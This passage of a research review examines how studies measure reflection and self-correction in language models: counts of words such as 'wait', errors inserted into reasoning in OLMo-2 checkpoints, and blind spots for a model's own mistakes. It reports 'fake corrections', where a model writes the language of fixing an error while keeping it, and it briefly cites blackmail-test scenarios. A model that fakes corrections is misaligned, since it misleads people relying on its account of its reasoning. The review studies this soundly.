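To find out whether RL had created the behaviour, Liu and colleagues gave the 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, using DeepSeek's own prompt. The base model already produced a fair amount of reflection, including one reply that read "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, also produced reflection.

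This rules out the strongest reading of the aha moment, that reflection was absent until RL produced it. A weaker reading, that RL made reflection more frequent, remains possible because R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. The two teams also measured different things. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their word list because it produced too many false positives, and used 15 more specific terms such as "recheck" and "think again". They combined the list with classifications by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Their count therefore can't show whether "wait" itself was as common before RL as after it.

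They also reported the share of questions for which at least one of eight replies contained reflection. Like pass@k, this measure makes a rare behaviour look common. If 5% of replies contain reflection, and the replies are independent, about 34% of questions will have at least one reply that does.

### Whether reflective replies are more accurate

Comparing the accuracy of replies with and without "wait" is a misleading way to test whether reflection repairs mistakes. Models may reflect more on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often, so replies with "wait" could be right less often even if reflection helps.

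d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, provide figures that show how much this matters. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with RL and collected more than a million transcripts from checkpoints along the way. GPT-4o then looked for shifts, meaning places where the model signals a rethink and changes its strategy. It found shifts in 6.31% of transcripts, and they did not become more frequent with training. On mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was right in 14.4% of replies with a shift and 32.7% of replies without one, a gap of about 18 percentage points. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared replies to the same problem, the gap fell to about 8 points. More than half of the apparent harm came from the choice of problems.

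Their headline comparison for this model, 2.57% accuracy with a shift against 16.44% without, is even more misleading because it pools mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. About 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In crosswords, replies with a shift were right about twice as often as the others, although the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the clue.

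Liu and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by comparing replies to the same question. They chose questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 replies to each, and compared the accuracy of replies with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective replies were no more accurate than the others. This is weak evidence against reflection, because that count includes any question R1-Zero always gets right, where reflection could not have improved accuracy.

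Even among attempts at the same question, a model is more likely to write "wait" when the attempt has started badly. Suppose it answers one question 100 times. Sixty attempts go well, and 95% of them end with the right answer. In the other 40, the model makes an early slip. Only 20% of these would normally end with the right answer, but the model writes "wait", reflects, and gets 50% right. The reflective replies are therefore right less often than the others (50% against 95%), even though reflection raised the overall score from 65% to 77%.

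Researchers can remove this selection by deciding when the model reflects. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model each question a second time, adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. So accuracy was lower when the model produced this kind of phrase spontaneously, but higher when the experimenters added it. Reflection itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole 8-point deficit seen with spontaneous shifts, though the experiment does not show that those shifts were useful.

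These are also small models with little improvement to explain. RL raised the Qwen model's mathematics score by only 4 points, whereas it raised R1-Zero's AIME score by more than 60. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did test DeepSeek-R1, which went through more training stages than R1-Zero, but they put the share of its transcripts with a shift at no more than 0.25% in one place and at 4.96% in another.

### Whether the answer changes

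Comparing the model's answer before and after it reflects gives more direct evidence. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 transcripts from each. They used a language model to mark every line where a transcript reached a possible final answer, and treated any text between two such answers as reflection, regardless of its wording. People who checked 426 of the marked answers judged that 94% had been marked correctly.

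More than 90% of the reflections did not change the answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easier tests, where there was less to correct.

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, which makes correction look rarer than it is. Suppose 100 transcripts contain four reflections each, and the model's first answer is wrong in 20 of the transcripts. If the model corrects three of those answers, only 0.75% of the 400 reflections are corrections, but the model has corrected 15% of its wrong answers.

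The method also misses corrections that come before the first answer. In the baker's problem, a model that writes "86 − 30 = 56. Wait, 12 × 8 is 96" has already reached a possible answer, so its change to 66 counts as a correction. If it catches the mistake right after writing 86, there is no earlier answer to compare, and the method treats the correction as part of the first attempt. Kang and colleagues therefore show that checking a finished answer seldom helps, but their result is little evidence about corrections made before that point.

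Their training experiment suggests why reflective models still score well. They fine-tuned two models on transcripts cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on transcripts with six answers instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for only 0.3. A developer who saw more reflection and higher scores in the same model could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had learned to correct itself.

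In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first complete solution in a transcript with later ones, for five models on AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions. Leaving out cases where both were right, later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 0.9% to 7.1%. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found a small net gain for every model, although the two studies share some models and a test. The results may differ because a model can write a bad second solution and still give its first answer at the end.

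Jiang and colleagues also added prompts to Qwen3-8B's reasoning that signalled an error, and sorted its responses into three types. In a true correction, the model finds the error and fixes it. In a refusal, it denies the error or leaves it alone. In a fake correction, it changes the wording but keeps reasoning from the mistake. For example, it might write "Right, let me redo that" and then subtract 30 from 86 again.

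| Where the prompt signalled an error | True | Fake | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

The experimenters prompted these responses, so the table does not show how often spontaneous corrections are fake. It does prove that a model can produce all the language of a correction without the substance, and a word count would score real and fake corrections the same.

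*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest definition of a real change of mind and tested much newer models. The researchers gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, which represent words through pictures and the placement of letters. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E stand for "Maine" ("M and A in E"). Language models first marked every moment that might be a change of mind, such as a reflective phrase, a failed check or a new answer. A moment counted as real only if there was an earlier position, an identifiable trigger, a change in the answer or the reasoning behind it, and support from the puzzle's clues.

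A third of the 19,165 candidate moments qualified. About one in eight led to an improvement that the model kept. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Candidate moments | Per 10,000 characters | Real change of mind | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 859 | 69.3 | 52.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 116 | 27.7 | 67.2% | 28.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2,624 | 24.0 | 14.7% | 5.7% |
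| Qwen 3.8 Max | 864 | 16.5 | 44.3% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 4,266 | 5.6 | 27.1% | 9.3% |

Kimi K3 had 37 times as many candidate moments as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only a fifth as many per character, because it wrote much more text. Neither figure predicts how often these moments were useful. The comparison is also slightly unfair because Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with their usual hidden reasoning switched off and studied the reasoning that these models wrote on request.

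In this study, an improvement could also mean using the clues better without reaching the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash made at least one such improvement on 171 of the 250 puzzles where its first and final answers were both wrong.

### Errors in the counts

Guo and colleagues tested how well simple reflective phrases identify effective revisions, using 110 transcripts in which people had confirmed 62 such revisions. The phrases flagged 85 places, of which 48 were effective revisions and 37 were false alarms, and missed the other 14 revisions. The count of 85 is about a third too high, and the error would be larger if the misses had not offset some of the false alarms. The full set of criteria flagged 60 places, 49 of them correctly.

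Some false alarms come from ordinary uses of the words. Liu and colleagues found a reply that described trying successive values of k, with the instruction to "increase k and check again". Other false alarms come from the prompt. For crosswords, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro prompted the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so it may just have been following instructions when it wrote those words.

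Corrections that a phrase count misses are harder to find, because a model can replace 86 with 96 without comment. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro recorded a shift only when the transcript contained an explicit cue, so they excluded silent corrections.

Vocabulary also differs between models. In Liu and colleagues' transcripts, the Qwen models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which the DeepSeek models never used, while the Llama models preferred "think again". A list based on one model family's transcripts will undercount reflection in another. Leaving out a single word can matter just as much. In *From Emergence to Control*, which a later section discusses, "wait" made up about 97% of the detected cases of reflection, but it is not on Liu and colleagues' list.

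Using a language model as the judge solves some of these problems but introduces errors of its own. For example, GPT-4o-mini labeled as reflection a reply that only searched for the largest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500, trying 496 and then 492. GPT-4o agreed well with human judges in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's study, with a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But even a good judge may be too inaccurate to measure rare events. If 2% of transcripts contain a real shift, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the rest, it will report a rate of 4.7%, and most of the transcripts it flags will contain no shift.

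### What counts are good for

Counting words takes so little compute that researchers can do it for every transcript at every checkpoint. This makes it a good way to notice changes in a model's behaviour and decide which checkpoints to study more closely. R1-Zero did come to write "wait" more often, whatever the cause. To compare checkpoints fairly, researchers should use the same questions, prompt and token limit each time, and report the count per thousand tokens as well as per reply.

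A count of phrases such as "wait" is much more informative when it is tied to a change from a wrong answer to a right one. In cases where Guo and colleagues could identify both a first and a final answer, the eleven models together corrected 115 of 1,560 wrong first answers and changed 33 of 744 right ones to wrong. In 103 of the 115 corrections, the answer went from wrong to right at a real change of mind in the transcript. This timing doesn't prove that the reflection caused the correction, but it is far better evidence of that than the word "wait" alone.

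The number of corrections in a transcript also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. A checkpoint with few corrections may be bad at noticing its errors, or it may have made few errors to notice. As training improves a model's first answers, the number of corrections could fall even while its ability to correct itself grows. Researchers can control for this by placing the same error in every checkpoint's reasoning and seeing which checkpoints recover.

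## Inserting errors into reasoning during pre-training

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (April 2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI gave checkpoints a piece of reasoning with a mistake in it and recorded whether they still reached the right answer. They were responding to DeepSeek's claim that reflection emerges during RL. Their checkpoints come from the pre-training of OLMo-2, before any mid-training, fine-tuning or RL, so those later stages can't explain the corrections these models make.

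They concluded that self-correction appears early in pre-training and improves steadily. Their transcripts are convincing evidence that it appears early. The steady improvement is harder to interpret, because a checkpoint that is better only at arithmetic will also score higher on this test.

### How the tests work

In the main test, the researchers put errors into correct solutions:

1. They take a question and a correct chain of thought, which comes with the dataset or from a stronger model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3).
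2. The stronger model adds small errors, so that the chain of thought leads to a wrong answer.
3. The researchers append the word "Wait," to the flawed chain of thought.
4. The checkpoint continues the text from there, and a program checks its final answer.

To test a checkpoint on its own errors, they first let it answer each question without help. They keep only the replies with wrong answers, append "Wait," to the checkpoint's reasoning, and let it continue.

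In one problem, Mark buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The inserted solution correctly calculates $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, but gives the total as $80. After "Wait,", a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?" It then identified the missing mechanic's fee and gave the correct total, $230. This checkpoint had been trained on 353 billion tokens, about 9% of its pre-training.

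The repair was easy in one respect, because the inserted text already included every calculation except the last addition. A checkpoint that often gets percentages wrong might even do better when given this flawed solution than when given the question alone.

Shah and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to create errors for the mathematics problems. The model turned each solution into a short computer program, changed the program in one of seven ways and turned the result back into words. Some changes altered a number or an operation, and others added a pointless step or left out a necessary one. After the researchers removed the versions that still gave the original answer, the 1,319 questions of GSM8K had yielded 9,070 flawed solutions.

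They built similar sets from five other tests. GSM8K-Platinum is a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, so those two overlap heavily. BIG-Bench Hard contains 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle. Two tests come from CRUXEval. One involves predicting the output of a short program, and the other involves finding an input that would produce a given output. TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, has no chains of thought to corrupt, so the researchers used a passage on a similar subject followed by a wrong answer. A checkpoint passes this last test by ignoring the misleading passage, so the test does not really measure self-correction.

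### Four measures and a classifier

Shah and colleagues call reflection explicit if the reply acknowledges a mistake in words, and implicit if the reply reaches the right answer without acknowledging one. The table shows invented results for 100 replies.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reply acknowledges a mistake | 18 | 12 |
| Reply does not | 14 | 56 |

The four measures are:

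- accuracy, the share of all replies with the right answer (32%);
- explicit reflection rate, the share that acknowledge a mistake, whether or not the answer is right (30%);
- explicit reflection accuracy, the share that acknowledge a mistake and get the right answer (18%);
- implicit reflection accuracy, the share that get the right answer without acknowledging a mistake (14%).

By these definitions, every right answer counts as reflection. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stipulation and argue that it fits the everyday sense of the word. But a checkpoint that worked out the answer from the question, without using the inserted solution, would also get credit for implicit reflection.

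DeepSeek-V3 classified whether each reply acknowledged a mistake. To check the classifier, 24 people labelled 360 replies from three of the tests. When it reported explicit reflection, it was nearly always right (precision of 0.95 to 1.00), but it found only 61% to 76% of the explicit reflections (recall of 0.61 to 0.76). The researchers accept that they will therefore under-report explicit reflection. The classifier's misses also inflate the count of implicit corrections. With the recall of 0.71 measured on GSM8K, about 29 of every 100 explicit corrections would count as implicit.

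A reply can count as explicit reflection even if it points to a mistake that isn't there. In one BIG-Bench Hard problem, the inserted solution counted three cabbages as one and so found 10 vegetables instead of 12. A checkpoint with 32 billion parameters responded "I forgot the onion!" and raised the total to 11, although the solution had already counted the onion. The study lists this reply among its examples of explicit reflection.

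### What the checkpoints did

The researchers tested 40 checkpoints: 19 with 7 billion parameters, 10 with 13 billion and 11 with 32 billion. The checkpoints had been trained on between 38 billion and 6,056 billion tokens. The table gives the number of checkpoints with at least one success on each test, and the correlation of two measures with the logarithm of training computation, which the researchers estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

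| Test | Inserted errors: checkpoints with a success | Inserted errors: correlation for accuracy | Own errors: checkpoints with a success | Own errors: correlation for accuracy | Own errors: correlation for explicit reflection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 | 0.73 | 35 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CRUXEval, find the input | 31 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CRUXEval, find the output | 40 | 0.72 | 22 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
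| GSM8K | 40 | 0.84 | 28 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 0.72 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Shah and colleagues tested each checkpoint on six datasets, for a total of 240 checkpoint-dataset pairs. In 231 pairs, the checkpoint recovered from at least one inserted error, and in 154 (64.2%) it corrected at least one error of its own. The paper describes the second result as success in "about 64.2% of task attempts", but the figure is the share of pairs with at least one success, not the share of their own errors that checkpoints corrected.

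The accuracy correlations for inserted errors average 0.76. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend. Correlation measures how regular a rise is, not how large, so a score that climbed from 1% to 2% could give the same correlation as one that climbed from 1% to 80%.

On GSM8K, explicit reflection accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of computation, compared with 0.01 for implicit reflection accuracy. So the improvement came with replies that acknowledged a mistake. DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* reports that the explicit reflection rate on GSM8K-Platinum rose from roughly 10% to 60%. These results are the study's best evidence that later checkpoints respond to the error and aren't just better at arithmetic. The evidence is not conclusive, because later checkpoints may also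 have learned what kind of sentence usually follows "Wait,".

When the errors were the models' own, the explicit reflection rate rose much more steadily than accuracy. Shah and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice their errors before they learn to fix them, but a growing tendency to express doubt after "Wait," would produce the same numbers.

The researchers also found that later checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model needed fewer words to solve a given number of GSM8K-Platinum problems. They attribute this to better reflection, but better arithmetic could again have the same effect. Among six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models also did better on the inserted errors. These are finished base models, so the results can't show when in pre-training the ability appeared.

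### One success in thousands of attempts

The figure of 231 out of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because one success is a very low bar on tests of this size. A checkpoint that solved one problem in 2,000 would have about a 99% chance of at least one success on the 9,070 GSM8K items, if the results were independent. Its chance would be about 2% on a set of 50 questions, which is all that the 32-billion-parameter models had for their own errors on GSM8K-Platinum. The difference between 231 and 154 therefore partly reflects the size of the datasets. Also, 23 of the 27 kinds of puzzle in BIG-Bench Hard are multiple choice, so guessing alone would produce many successes.

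Some of the study's printed successes are doubtful. One problem asks how much water is in a mixture of drinks after a spill. A checkpoint had wrongly answered 14.67 litres, and after "Wait," it rounded this up to 15 because the answer should be a whole number. The correct answer happens to be 15. For TriviaQA, a reply counts as right if the correct answer appears anywhere in it. Another checkpoint was therefore marked correct for giving 3, 3.14159, 3.142 and 3.141 when asked for pi to three decimal places.

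An inserted text can also contain a clue to its mistake. One flawed solution in BIG-Bench Hard includes the sentence "Wait, I forgot to count the couch" but leaves the total at 9. The checkpoint repeated the remark about the couch and changed the total to 10. The researchers had removed such remarks from the CRUXEval sets, but at least this one remained in BIG-Bench Hard.

None of this casts much doubt on the radiator example, where the checkpoint found the actual mistake and corrected it. That example alone shows that a model can do this without RL, and the count of 231 adds little further evidence.

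### The trigger experiment

To find out what "Wait," contributes, Shah and colleagues ran the GSM8K-Platinum test with three endings to the flawed solution: no added text, the standard "Wait,", and "Wait, I made a mistake". Checkpoints did best with "Wait, I made a mistake", second best with "Wait,", and worst with no added text. Even with no added text, they recovered more often as pre-training progressed.

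The score with "Wait," was close to a weighted average of the other two:

acc_Wait = e × acc_B + (1 − e) × i_acc_A

Here e is the explicit reflection rate after "Wait,", acc_B is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and i_acc_A is the implicit reflection accuracy with no trigger. For a hypothetical checkpoint with e = 40%, acc_B = 60% and i_acc_A = 15%, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15% = 33%. If further pre-training raised e to 70% and changed nothing else, the predicted accuracy would rise to 46.5%.

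Shah and colleagues conclude that explicit reflection causes the gain. The comparison of A with B supports part of this claim, namely that an admission of error makes a checkpoint more likely to fix the solution. Both conditions use the same questions and flawed solutions, so the added words must cause the difference.

But the experiment does not show that a checkpoint has detected an error when it writes such an admission itself. Every solution in the test is wrong, so the admission is always true, even if the checkpoint produces it at random. The formula fits that possibility rather well, because acc_B is an average over all the problems. If checkpoints wrote admissions mainly when they had detected a mistake they could fix, they should do better than this average on those problems, and the formula would predict too low a score.

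The three conditions help separate noticing an error from repairing it. In condition B, the checkpoint is told that there is a mistake, so its score depends mostly on whether it can find and repair the mistake. Even when the experimenters had located the error, four finished models solved fewer than 40% of problems in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026). A checkpoint with a low score after "Wait," may therefore have noticed the mistake but lacked the skill to correct it.

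### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most important missing comparison is between accuracy after an inserted error and accuracy on the same questions from scratch. In a hypothetical example, an early checkpoint solves 10% of the problems from scratch and 8% after an inserted error, while a later one solves 60% from scratch and 48% after an error. Accuracy after an error has risen sixfold, but the error lowers each checkpoint's score by a fifth, so the later one is no better at recovering from it. Shah and colleagues ran the original tests to collect the checkpoints' own errors, so they had the data for this comparison but did not report it.

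Studies of fully trained models often include a comparison without the inserted error. *From Architecture to Output* (2026), for example, asked each question again without showing the model any earlier answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) compared accuracy with and without inserted errors. All the models it tested recovered from some of the errors, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

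Another useful control is to append "Wait," to correct solutions. A checkpoint that claims a mistake in 60% of flawed solutions and 5% of correct ones can tell them apart, whereas one that does so in 60% of both has only learned to express doubt. The datasets of Shah and colleagues contain no correct solutions, so a checkpoint isn't penalized for rejecting everything. Condition B needs the same check, because "Wait, I made a mistake" might lead a checkpoint to abandon a right answer as readily as a wrong one.

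Condition A omits the trigger. Recovery from inserted errors improved there too, so "Wait," can't be responsible for the whole trend. But better arithmetic could still explain the improvement, and the researchers ran this condition only on GSM8K-Platinum.

In a further test without a trigger, reported in an appendix, Shah and colleagues gave checkpoints the question and the flawed reasoning, followed by either the right or the wrong answer, and measured the perplexity of the reasoning and answer together. The checkpoints assigned the wrong answer a higher probability, as one would expect from models trained to continue a text consistently. The gap narrowed during pre-training and came close to zero for some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, but the right answer never became more probable.

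Like loss, perplexity is an average over tokens, so a small gap can hide a strong preference. If the reasoning and answer total 100 tokens and the model gives the wrong answer ten times the probability of the right one, the two perplexities differ by only about 2%. The test also doesn't let the checkpoint rework the problem before the answer. It suggests that flawed reasoning still has some influence on even the largest checkpoints, but it doesn't measure how well they could correct it.

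### Whether the model ignores the inserted text

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a fuller set of controls on fully trained reasoning models. They placed an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters often carried the error through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. The table shows how often the largest version did this on GSM8K and how changes to the test affected the rate.

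| Change to the test | Wrong reasoning followed by a right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| End the reasoning immediately after the error | 80.1% |
| Remove the question | 66.8% |
| Begin the final answer with "Based on my thinking above" | 62.6% |
| Add "Wait" to the reasoning | 30.3% |
| Use newly written problems | 71.6% |

The last row is evidence against the model having memorized the answers. The drop after "Wait" occurred because the word led the model to fix more errors within the reasoning itself, and those cases no longer fit the table's description.

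Phan and colleagues removed the question to test whether the model was ignoring the flawed reasoning and solving the problem again. Because it still recovered in two thirds of cases, they conclude that it was not. But the model could solve the problem again without seeing the question if the reasoning repeats the numbers. In their example, 3 of 16 eggs are eaten and 4 go into muffins, and the reasoning includes all three numbers. To rule out that the model is solving the problem again, the researchers would also have to remove numbers from the reasoning.

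Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so their design included a comparison with solving from scratch. They changed one step of the model's own correct solution, removed everything after it and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K, the instruction-trained model Gemma-2-9B-IT still reached the right answer in 96.1% of cases. It explicitly corrected the error in only 1.6% of all cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5%. Jia and Mu call these latter cases "bypass" and take them as a sign that the written step had little influence on the answer. Shah and colleagues would count them as implicit reflection.

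Reading the transcripts does not reliably show which description is better. When Jia and Mu gave a language model four sets of instructions for judging the same 15,336 recoveries from several tests, the share it labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The number of wrong answers did not depend on the judge, so it is the safer measure.

That number varied greatly with task difficulty. After similar numerical errors, the model gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. This supports the simpler explanation of the OLMo-2 results. As pre-training makes word problems easier for a model, inserted errors should do less harm, even if no separate ability to correct mistakes is growing. Jia and Mu wanted to test the base version of Gemma too, but at most 22% of its replies had the step-by-step format that their method requires.

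Recovery also depends on the kind of error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li et al., 2024) increased a number in a correct solution by either 1 or 101, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4 also recovered more often from numbers miscopied from earlier text than from new miscalculations, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. Shah and colleagues pooled their seven kinds of change into one score per dataset. Plotting a separate curve for each kind would show whether checkpoints learn to spot a number that contradicts the question before they learn to spot a faulty calculation.

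### Why the results for own errors are weaker

The same design has more problems when the checkpoint made the errors itself. To give all checkpoints of a given size the same questions, Shah and colleagues kept only those that every one of these checkpoints had answered wrongly. This left 140 GSM8K questions for the 7-billion-parameter models, 129 for the 13-billion and 68 for the 32-billion.

This selection removes every question that a model learned to answer during pre-training, leaving those on which it made the least progress. One would expect low accuracy and weak correlations on such questions, and the researchers point this out about the accuracy. These results therefore don't show that self-correction hardly improved. A late checkpoint might be good at fixing the mistakes it makes on ordinary problems, but the test contains few such problems.

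The set of own errors probably contains an unusually large share of faulty questions. GSM8K-Platinum has 8% fewer questions than GSM8K, but the set is 19% smaller for the 7-billion-parameter models and 26% smaller for the 32-billion-parameter ones. This suggests that many of the questions that every checkpoint failed were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key, which a model can't reach by correcting its reasoning.

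Chance also creates apparent corrections. A checkpoint that fails a question once may get it right on a second attempt without detecting its error. If a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint had a 1% chance of solving each of its 113 GSM8K-Platinum questions on a new attempt, it would have a 68% chance of solving at least one. A control would sample new replies to the same questions, some from scratch and some by continuing the wrong reasoning without "Wait,". Shah and colleagues report neither kind of sample for errors the model made itself.

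Finally, every checkpoint gets the same questions but continues its own reasoning, so the mistakes differ between checkpoints. An early checkpoint might leave out half of the problem, while a later one might make a single subtle slip that is harder to find. Inserted errors avoid this difficulty, but a model's response to them may not predict how it handles its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the finished models it tested were worse at correcting their own errors than at correcting errors from an outside source.

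## Whether models correct their own errors as well as inserted ones

Users of a finished model mostly need it to catch its own mistakes, but the clearest results for the OLMo-2 checkpoints concern mistakes that experimenters inserted. Recovery from inserted errors can overstate how well a model fixes its own, even if it checks both in the same way.

Suppose a model checks each step by redoing the calculation, with the same chance of error as the first time. Half of the steps are easy, with a 2% error rate, and half are hard, with a 60% error rate. If an experimenter inserts errors evenly across all the steps, the model repairs 98% of those in easy steps and 40% of those in hard ones, or 69% overall. But about 97% of the model's own errors occur in hard steps, so it repairs only 42% of its own errors overall. This gap might grow as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes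 an "error depth hypothesis" that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct.

Experimenters designing such a test decide whether to use the model's own error or an inserted one, whether the error appears in the user's message or in the model's reply, how early it comes, and how natural it looks.

### Synthetic and natural errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to correct their own errors in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, the researchers replaced one to four steps, each with a wrong step, the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step.

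To test the models, they cut each solution off just after its first error and let the model continue. They graded separately whether the next step flagged the mistake (recognition) and whether the step after that was right (correction). Some errors were synthetic, generated by the same program that had produced the training errors. The others were natural, made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

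On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94% of synthetic errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognized 83% of synthetic errors but only 20% of natural ones. The Qwen model did better on multiplication, recognizing 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of synthetic ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the mistake.

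The synthetic errors were individually realistic. Given 10,000 tries at the same step, the program that generated them exactly reproduced at least 95% of a sample of natural multiplication errors. But it placed errors at random, whereas a model makes an error at a step where it is likely to produce that wrong result, so a second try will often repeat it. The natural errors came from a sibling of the tested model, so this experiment did not quite test a model on its own errors.

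*Thought Branches* (2025) found a similar effect in scenarios that test whether a model will blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by a person or another model hardly changed the model's decisions when inserted into its reasoning, and the model often ignored or overwrote them. Sentences sampled from the model itself had much larger effects. If the same is true of mistakes in mathematics, models will recover more easily from an error written by a person or another model than from one they could have written themselves.

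### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench*, by the independent researcher Ken Tsui, presents the same error as either the user's or the model's own. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. In the external condition, the user's message contains the question and the sentence "The answer is 3." In the internal condition, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3." and lets the model continue, a technique known as prefilling. Most closed models don't allow prefilling, which is one reason these studies mainly use open ones.

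Tsui tested 14 open models that were not reasoning models on three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions in which language models had made genuine mistakes. The score was the share of replies that reached the right final answer. The "blind spot" compares the two conditions:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error ÷ accuracy after an external error)

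A blind spot of 0% means that a model recovers equally often from internal and external errors, and 100% means that it recovers only from external ones. On the GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of external errors and 1.9% of internal ones, so its blind spot was 97%. The average blind spot across all models and problem sets was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the closed models that allowed prefilling, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

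Adding the word "Wait" after the internal error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. Mean accuracy rose from 29% to 75%, close to the 80% the models achieved with external errors. The models were evidently able to fix most of these mistakes but did not do so without the added word.

Part of the blind spot may arise because models readily end a reply that looks finished. In the 1 + 1 example, the model stopped after "The answer is 3." In the external condition, the model always has to write a reply, and "Wait" similarly makes stopping unnatural. On the trivial questions, accuracy was higher after "Wait" (95.7%) than in the external condition (91.0%). Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who appears to have made the error from the effect of its place in the conversation.

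In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 into a model's reasoning and then always asked it to check that reasoning, so it could not just stop. In some conditions they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note in the system's memory. The most effective of these raised the share of replies that explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and made no significant difference in the other two. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points in a control experiment, so repetition alone does not explain the effect.

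Final answers changed much less, by at most 17 points and never significantly, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. With only 30 problems per combination, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In another of its tests, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim came from its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source. The apparent source of an error can therefore affect the model's answer as well as whether the model points out the error.

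### How fine-tuning may hide the ability

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning examples. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 transcripts from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

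The blind spot is a ratio, so it can shrink when a model gets worse at fixing external errors. On the GSM8K problems, the fine-tuned model's accuracy after an internal error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its accuracy after an external error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Its blind spot there was 35%, and it would have been 44% if its accuracy on external errors had stayed the same, so most of the improvement came from fixing more internal errors.

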